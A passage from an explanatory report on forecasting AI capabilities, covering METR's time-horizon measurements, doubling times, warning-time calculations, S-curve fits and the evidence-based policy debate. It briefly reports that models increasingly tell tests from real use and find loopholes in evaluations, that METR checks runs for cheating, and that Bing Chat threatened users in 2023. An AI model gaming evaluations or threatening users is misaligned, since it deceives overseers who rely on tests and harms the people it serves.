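# Extrapolating AI Capability Trends and Choosing Thresholds of Concern

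## Judging future risk from today's systems: the argument and its terms

Trend extrapolation means forecasting what AI systems will be able to do by extending the measured rate at which they have improved. Such forecasts are useful to governments and AI companies because laws and safeguards take months or years to prepare. Some companies have also set capability thresholds, which are abilities described in advance that trigger safeguards or some other response once a model has them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated policies for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Many people rely on a simpler snapshot judgement, in which they infer AI's future risk from what systems can and cannot do at the time.

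The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A single general-purpose model can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the testers' work of choosing prompts, tools and sometimes extra training to bring out the most the model can do.

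METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the research organisation publishes its measurements, describes the work needed to measure a model. Staff first try the model on a small practice set, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures caused by the set-up. They then run the main tasks six times each and look for runs in which the model cheated. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

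METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model is typically several times faster. The doubling time is how long a measured quantity, here the horizon, takes to double.

These numbers measure capabilities, not harm. A capability is something a model can do. Before it injures anybody, someone has to get hold of the model and want to misuse it, or the model has to go wrong on its own somewhere that matters, and then the existing defences have to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Whether that capability leads to more break-ins depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more, which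 the experts call uncertain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and they trace some of the disagreement among forecasters to people forecasting different stages.

### The hidden premise

Written out, the snapshot judgement is short:

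1. Today's systems cannot do X.
2. Therefore X needs no preparation now.

As it stands, this does not follow. Suppose a river is two metres below the top of its bank. The town is dry, but whether anyone should be filling sandbags depends on how fast the water is rising and how long the sandbags take to fill. The conclusion about AI follows if we add a similar premise, that the warning time (the time expected to pass before systems can do X) is longer than the time needed to respond. Without that premise, the conclusion can be wrong even if the observation about today's systems is accurate.

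Some people who argue this way believe that AI built with present methods will never do X, which is in effect a claim of infinite warning time. They may be right for some values of X, but the claim needs an argument about the limits of the methods. A list of present failures supports it only weakly.

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, anyone can calculate the warning time. Call the present level L, the threshold T and the doubling time d. After a time t the level will be L × 2^(t/d). Set that equal to T, solve for t, and the result is:

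warning time = doubling time × log2(threshold level / present level)

The logarithm just counts the doublings that separate the present from the threshold.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported 27 hours as the highest time horizon among public models. This example uses that figure as the present level and a task that would occupy a person for a month, or about 167 working hours, as the threshold. The threshold is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that anything dangerous begins at 167 hours. Choosing a real one requires evidence about danger and a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, as participants acknowledged in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's summary of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit. The illustrative threshold is about 6.2 times the present level, or 2.6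 doublings above it.

Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the 2.6 doublings needed to reach the crossing would take about 9.5 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months, which would put the crossing about 18 months away.

Suppose a response takes a year. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the response should have started two and a half months ago, but if it doubles every seven months, there are six months to spare. Both conclusions start from the same measurement, a 27-hour horizon, and studying what models can do today more closely would not show which is right.

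Allowing a year for a response is not pessimistic, at least when the response is a law. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Brazil's main AI bill dates from 2023, passed the senate in December 2024 and had not become law when they wrote in February 2025.

### How much the inputs matter

The formula is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table applies an error of that size to the 27-hour figure, and also shows the effect of raising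 the threshold from a month's work to a year's.

| Present horizon | Threshold | Doublings | Warning time at 3.6 months per doubling | Warning time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 167 hours (a month) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 62 hours (27 × 2.3) | 167 hours | 1.4 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 12 hours (27 ÷ 2.3) | 167 hours | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 27 hours | 2,000 hours (a year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

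At the faster rate, misjudging the present level is enough to determine whether a response that takes a year arrives in time. Raising the threshold twelvefold adds only 13 months, so disputes over how high to set it sometimes involve less time than people think.

The stability of the doubling time is also less reassuring than it looks. ErnestScribbler shows that different analyses of the same data give nearly the same rate, but this leaves open whether future growth will match the rate of the past few months or that of the past several years. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about 50 minutes and the doubling time was seven months, the same calculation gave a warning time of nearly four and a half years. Subtracting the 20 months since then would leave 33 months, but the formula now gives between 9.5 and 18. The two measurements use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but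 a warning time can clearly shrink by more than the time that has passed.

So even a sound snapshot judgement goes out of date. At the seven-month rate, the judgement that no preparation is needed yet is right in November 2026 but wrong by about June 2027. Anyone who relies on such a judgement has to keep checking it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if the most consequential capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

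### Snapshots that are wrong about the present

A snapshot of current AI capabilities is often out of date or incomplete, though we have assumed so far that it is accurate. People commonly underestimate the present level in three ways.

Weak elicitation is one reason a test can understate what a model can do. Success at a task shows that the model can do it, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester gave it poor tools or too little room to work. METR therefore checks whether each model was allowed enough text to finish the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models also now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

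Outsiders also never see some models. A developer finishes a model before selling it, so the public always learns of new capabilities at least slightly late. METR publishes horizons only for public models, skips some of those because it lacks the staff, and warns readers not to take its list as "a complete record of the most capable models". Giving an evaluator better access does not necessarily solve the problem for everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public information about how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers without most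 of the grounds for METR's conclusions.

The third problem, probably the most widespread, is that people form an impression of AI from a model they tried some time ago and do not revise it. At 3.6 months per doubling, a year-old impression of the time horizon is too low by a factor of ten, and at seven months by a factor of about three. Careful readers can make this mistake too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some simple-looking tasks that models still found hard, including counting the objects in a picture, spatial reasoning, and recovering from a small mistake in a long job. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so anybody who quotes the list in December 2026 is relying on evidence at least a year old. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who are in charge of the report, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun to issue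 updates between editions because a yearly one could not keep up.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made this complaint the main point of a 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a good short statement of the trend view. Schrittwieser observed that people see AI make mistakes when writing a program and conclude that it will never program as well as a human, although a few years earlier AI writing programs at all would have been science fiction. Others compare two successive models in conversation, notice little difference, and conclude that progress has stopped. The essay compares this to the first weeks of Covid-19, when case numbers were small but doubling quickly, and much of the public and many officials judged the threat by the current numbers.

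The comparison is good in one respect, since a low level tells you little about what is coming if you ignore the growth rate. But epidemiologists knew why cases were doubling (each infected person infected several more), so they also knew roughly what would end the doubling. The time-horizon trend is a curve fitted to past data, and nobody has an equally well-tested explanation for it. Schrittwieser's argument is therefore much stronger against the snapshot judgement than in favour of any particular date.

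A snapshot can also overestimate what today's systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better on tests before release than their practical usefulness would suggest, because the tests leave out many of the complications of real work.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In politics, the snapshot judgement usually appears as a rule that governments should regulate AI in response to observed harms. Casper and colleagues, who criticise the strict form of this rule, collected several examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several members of Congress opposed the state's AI safety bill SB 1047 partly because it targeted future risks without empirical support. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, opposed any departure from existing regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning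 the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, arguing that there are no past data to calibrate them. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, proposed that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy" to address them.

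This argument has merit. Rules are hard to repeal, and a rule written for an imagined system may fit the real one badly. Requiring evidence also provides a stopping point, which speculation lacks because anyone can think of another X. The Bommasani group also called for action in the meantime, through a registry of models, evaluation and incident reporting, and a blueprint that matches candidate policies to different conditions in society. A government with such a blueprint would already be preparing for capabilities that no system yet has.

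Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in February 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on the causes. Some effects are hard to measure, so a policy that follows the evidence will neglect them. Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and they complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path* had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

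Industry ties are a reason to read an article carefully, but they do not make its standard of evidence wrong. The history of tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, as they can most reasonable demands. The point about unprecedented harm is stronger than either of these. Even so, Challenger had a fixed design with a known weakness, and its record of success misled people about a danger that was there all along. AI adds a further difficulty because the systems change from year to year, so a clean record may belong to a model nobody uses any more.

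The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is less sharp for harms that build up slowly and can be remedied quickly, since there is time to wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues put labour-market changes in this group, and would base policy on observed effects on jobs and productivity. For safety and security, they would base it on AI capabilities. That seems right, because for these risks, collecting conclusive evidence and then responding can easily take longer than the warning time.

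Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation, which resolves part of the dispute. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and they concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work. It might require them to register large models, let outsiders assess them, or report incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden or that it will lead to stricter laws later. The reply is that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it, and that if the information persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on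 which AI researchers across the world agree, likewise asked policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that would generate evidence.

This is a good answer for cheap measures, but it doesn't tell a government when to adopt an expensive one. The appeal to evidence doesn't favour only the sceptics there, because a measured doubling time is also an observation. Someone who declines to extrapolate from it and concludes that nothing needs doing this year is still forecasting that the rate will be slow enough. Sceptics may have good grounds for that forecast, but they need to argue for it, just as people who predict rapid progress do.

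Sarma and colleagues suggest following the approach of defence planners, who prepare for a contingency if it is plausible and grave enough, without waiting to agree on its probability. The planners would decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider. The proposed triggers include an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, which is close to the one-month task in the example above, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. People with very different forecasts could accept triggers like these today, provided that someone can measure them.

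## METR's time horizons: measuring how fast AI agents improve

The warning-time example took both its inputs, the present horizon and its doubling time, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's plot of time horizons against release dates is probably the best-known chart of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the plot with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

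The plot is meant to express ability in a unit people already know: time. A score of 62% on a benchmark means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have some sense of the difference between a ten-minute job and a two-day one.

### From tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The version of the test introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a human from about a second to more than 20 hours. A task of a few minutes might be to look up a fact, while longer ones involve building working software or training a machine-learning model.

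Next, METR finds out how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. If too few people succeed, or nobody tries, an expert estimates the time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the case for 29% of the tasks.

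Each model then attempts every task several times as an agent, meaning it can run commands and see the results. Each attempt either passes or fails.

Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, with a wide band of mixed results in between. METR summarises each model's results with a logistic curve, which statisticians often use for probabilities because it stays between 0 and 1. Let t be the time a task takes a person and p the probability that the model passes it. The curve is:

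log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles, and β sets how steep the fall is. Solving for p gives a form that is easier to calculate with:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A computer finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most probable. Tasks that belong to a large family of similar tasks count for less, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result. The value h is the 50% horizon, because when t equals h the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. For 80%, the same equation gives:

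80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, Alexander Barry's 2026 note for METR on modelling choices gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. A β of 0.6 fits both. On a one-hour task, (1/12)^0.6 is about 0.23, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.23, or 82%. It falls to 66% on a four-hour task, 50% at twelve hours and 40% at twenty-four. On this curve, requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the model's horizon from twelve hours to 71 minutes.

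Finally, METR plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling covers the same height and exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR fits a line through the models that were the best available when they came out, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding from the data and not a product of the method. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on the models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either. In a hyperbolic trend, the growth rate itself keeps rising. These fits don't show whether growth will eventually flatten into an S-curve.

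### What a five-hour horizon means

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work unattended for that long. The model usually finishes much sooner, partly because it takes fewer steps. METR observes that agents often write code in a single pass where a person would build it up by trial and error. If a model ran for days on a task and failed, that running time would not increase its horizon.

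Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, explains in a January note for METR (2026) that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have seen earlier.

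The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks, and an AI tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Making two or three attempts at a task therefore helps less than it would if each had an independent 50% chance of success.

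People also can't hand over all work shorter than the horizon. Kwa notes that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The test can't measure horizons at that level. Putting p = 0.99 into the example above gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 20 seconds, but the data hardly constrain that end of the curve. Measuring this horizon properly would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length and almost no mistakes in the tasks, because if 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

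METR compares AI agents with contractors who have never seen the code before, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project would often be quicker.

### Three versions in twenty months

The first version, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, and models soon approached the limit of what it could measure. Only 14 of the tasks took people eight hours or more, too few to distinguish well between a five-hour horizon and a ten-hour one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the number of long tasks to 31. METR also changed the software it used to run the tests, which affected the results only slightly. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far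 behind the best models to affect the trend.

After four months, the best model was too capable for this version to measure reliably. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had favoured shallow curves and inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

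Kinniment and colleagues published the third version in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and more open-ended ones that are harder to score.

The table shows how the horizons of selected models changed. To get the 95% intervals, METR repeatedly resamples the tasks and attempts at random, recalculates the horizon each time, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

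| Model | Release | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, January 2026 tasks | 95% interval, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
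| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and accounts for the March correction. The rows above it do not, so the final jump is slightly larger than it looks.

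In the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from one hour to more than five. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, and the two models' intervals do not overlap. The table is much less informative over shorter periods. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out three months apart, and their intervals overlap so much that the data barely distinguish the two models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that figure literally, because the model had passed nearly everything in the test.

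It would be a mistake to add November's 27-hour time horizon to this table. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be only 1.2 doublings in nine months. That is one doubling every 7.7 months, half the speed that Kinniment and colleagues found. The new tasks may be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, gives a doubling every 3.8 months, which is consistent with the rate Kinniment and colleagues found. Either way, it is safest to calculate a growth rate from models tested on the same tasks.

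### Which window and which tasks

Even on one set of tasks, the doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. METR calculated it for three starting years, and the last column shows how much growth each rate would produce in a year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks | Growth in a year at the January 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
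| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 figure for the January tasks borrows the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

These differences lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the slowest of the January rates gives about 100 hours a year later and the fastest about 460. Fitting the trend over a long window averages out noise, but if growth sped up around 2024, it also includes a slower period that has ended. A short window picks up the change sooner but relies on only a few models, so a lucky result at either end can change the slope.

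People who quote the trend often don't mention which period it covers. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months, and four is closer to the rate since 2023. In January 2026, Kwa still listed the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, among the work's most important results. In the same note, Kwa mentioned that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

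The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between METR's January rates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. It shows no return to the seven-month pace and no clear further acceleration.

The measured trend depends on the tasks as well as the window. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizon of the November version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and admits that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

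A few tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. About 15% of the tasks are public, and Barry recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from four AI research problems, on which Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of its attempts and its predecessor passed between none and half. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, rather than a result of the model having seen the answers in training, because the model is unusually good at this type of problem. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

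Outside METR's task set, the horizon can differ much more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on easy-to-check software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on METR's tasks for operating a computer by looking at the screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it was measured on.

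### Errors in the hours and errors in the trend

METR's intervals account for chance in which tasks were included in the test. Kwa admits to having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The intervals leave out other sources of error, several of which matter most for the newest models.

One comes from the shape of the curve. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can allow for such failures only by sloping gently. A gentle slope also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, where there are few results to contradict it. Without the easy failures, the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% sooner. Barry tried about ten other reasonable ways of drawing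 the curve, and for recent models they lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The human times are rough too. By Barry's estimate, four out of five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert guesses fall within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks it lists as longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though Barry can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

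METR also makes an error in the opposite direction by ignoring people's failed attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures in the November 2026 reanalysis, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. These corrections partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

The doubling time, by contrast, hardly changed in that reanalysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, which shifts the trend line up the logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

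The error distorts the trend only if it grows with task length, and the data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in these estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

Suppose horizons measured at around five hours are really half that, while those of an hour or less are correct. Then the rise from one hour to five in 2025 was a rise to only two and a half, and the doubling time over those nine months was 6.8 months, not 3.9. The long-run trend would barely change. If GPT-2 could do two-second tasks in 2019, the climb to five hours took about 13 doublings, and losing one of them changes the doubling time from 6.2 months to 6.7. So the long-run rate is well established, but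 the evidence for a recent acceleration depends much more on tasks that nobody has timed.

ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test this. If it did, the human times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and growth would look slower than it was.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined a different assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs, much as a school exam question can be judged hard because good candidates fail it, however long the examiner expected it to take. They then compared difficulty with human time.

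The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the AIs than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold increases, but the first required much less improvement. Curves that allowed for the flat stretch also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on all twelve measures.

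This mainly affects how to read one part of the plot. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling the result was almost identical to METR's chart. By assuming a straight line, METR apparently measured ability rather well but slightly mislabelled it in minutes. The labels are least reliable for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which include GPT-4, and the best models passed that range long ago. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

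METR's method depends on tasks that take humans longer also being harder for AI. This holds well for METR's software tasks but not everywhere. METR found only a weak connection for questions about videos. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and the models' success rate, and Kwa cannot explain why. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, since difficulty could flatten out again or rise sharply. The best public models already have time horizons of 27 hours, so the next doubling will take them beyond the range the two statisticians could check.

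## Whether the curve will continue: exponentials, S-curves and sudden jumps

Exponential growth cannot continue forever. Bacteria in a dish double at a steady rate until food runs short, and then their number levels off, forming an S-curve, or logistic curve. The amount added each month rises until the inflection point, where the curve is steepest, and falls afterwards. The time horizon may well follow such a curve eventually. People disagree about when it will bend, and past measurements are little help in predicting this.

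Suppose one quantity doubles every period without limit, while another starts out in the same way but has a ceiling of 100.

| Period | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | Exponential ÷ S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 11 |

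The upper end of METR's interval for a single model is often about twice the central estimate. With measurements that rough, nobody could confidently tell these curves apart before about period 7, when the S-curve has passed its inflection point. Measuring several models helps a little. But an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 would keep looking exponential for about three more periods, so ruling out one ceiling does little to rule out a higher one.

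### The claim that growth had already begun to slow

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best-known case for an early inflection point. It fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best available at its release, and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but put the inflection point far in the future.

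Their curve has the form:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the inflection point, so the curve's ceiling is γ and its value at the inflection point is γ/2. The best models had horizons of one and a half to two hours in mid-2025, so a curve with its inflection point at that time levels off at between three and four hours.

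Newer models soon exceeded the predicted ceiling. The newest model in the data was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, had a time horizon of nearly five hours, which was above the ceiling. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, even the lower end of METR's confidence interval was above it.

The S-curve nevertheless fitted the 15 models very closely, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, because Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of 11 minutes instead of 5.4 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only about 30 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by a tenth adds 190. The last few models therefore determine the curve's shape, and the six years of earlier growth have little effect on it. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor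 of two counts equally anywhere on the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two fits in minutes is unfair to METR's.

Their other model is more interesting, because it offers a reason for growth to slow. It splits a system's ability into two parts. Base ability comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reasoning ability comes from later training, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), that teaches the model to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI introduced the first such reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

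horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

For a model without reasoning training, the last term is zero. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first one bends, grows more slowly as each of the others bends, and levels off after the last. A series of separate inventions can therefore look like one long exponential, which will end if the inventions stop.

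When this model was fitted to METR's data, the inflection point for base ability fell on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened, so the second half of 2026 was a fair test of the model.

METR's original seven-month trend gives a horizon of four or five hours for July 2026, and the two-part model gives roughly the same. In the model, reasoning had by then reached about half its final value and base ability more than half, so neither could more than double. The horizon could therefore grow less than fourfold, to a plateau below 20 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, well above that plateau, although on different tasks. Horizons were also still doubling every few months, so the flattening had not come when the model predicted.

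Later measurements thus refute both dated predictions. Ge and colleagues also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own. Their main point was that such forecasts are fragile, and the measurements don't refute it. METR's exponential forecast proved fragile too. Starting from 50 minutes in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about six hours for November 2026, less than a quarter of the measured figure. Sceptics who took the paper as grounds for expecting a figure below METR's trend were right that the forecast was uncertain, but the measured figure was above the trend.

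### Growth that speeds up

Growth could also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The usual argument for this is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The best-known forecast of this kind is the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Ramez Naam, who thinks the scenario greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, criticizes its accelerating curve in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

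If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + ... = 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in three years. Shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results would stop any real system from following this curve to the end, but the horizon could become extremely long before they did.

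This kind of growth is as hard to spot early as an S-curve. After a year, the horizon in the example is only 1.4 times what a steady 3.6-month doubling would have produced, a difference well within METR's margin of error. After two years, it is more than 13 times the steady-doubling figure.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

All these forecasts rest on a single set of tasks, mostly in software. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks.

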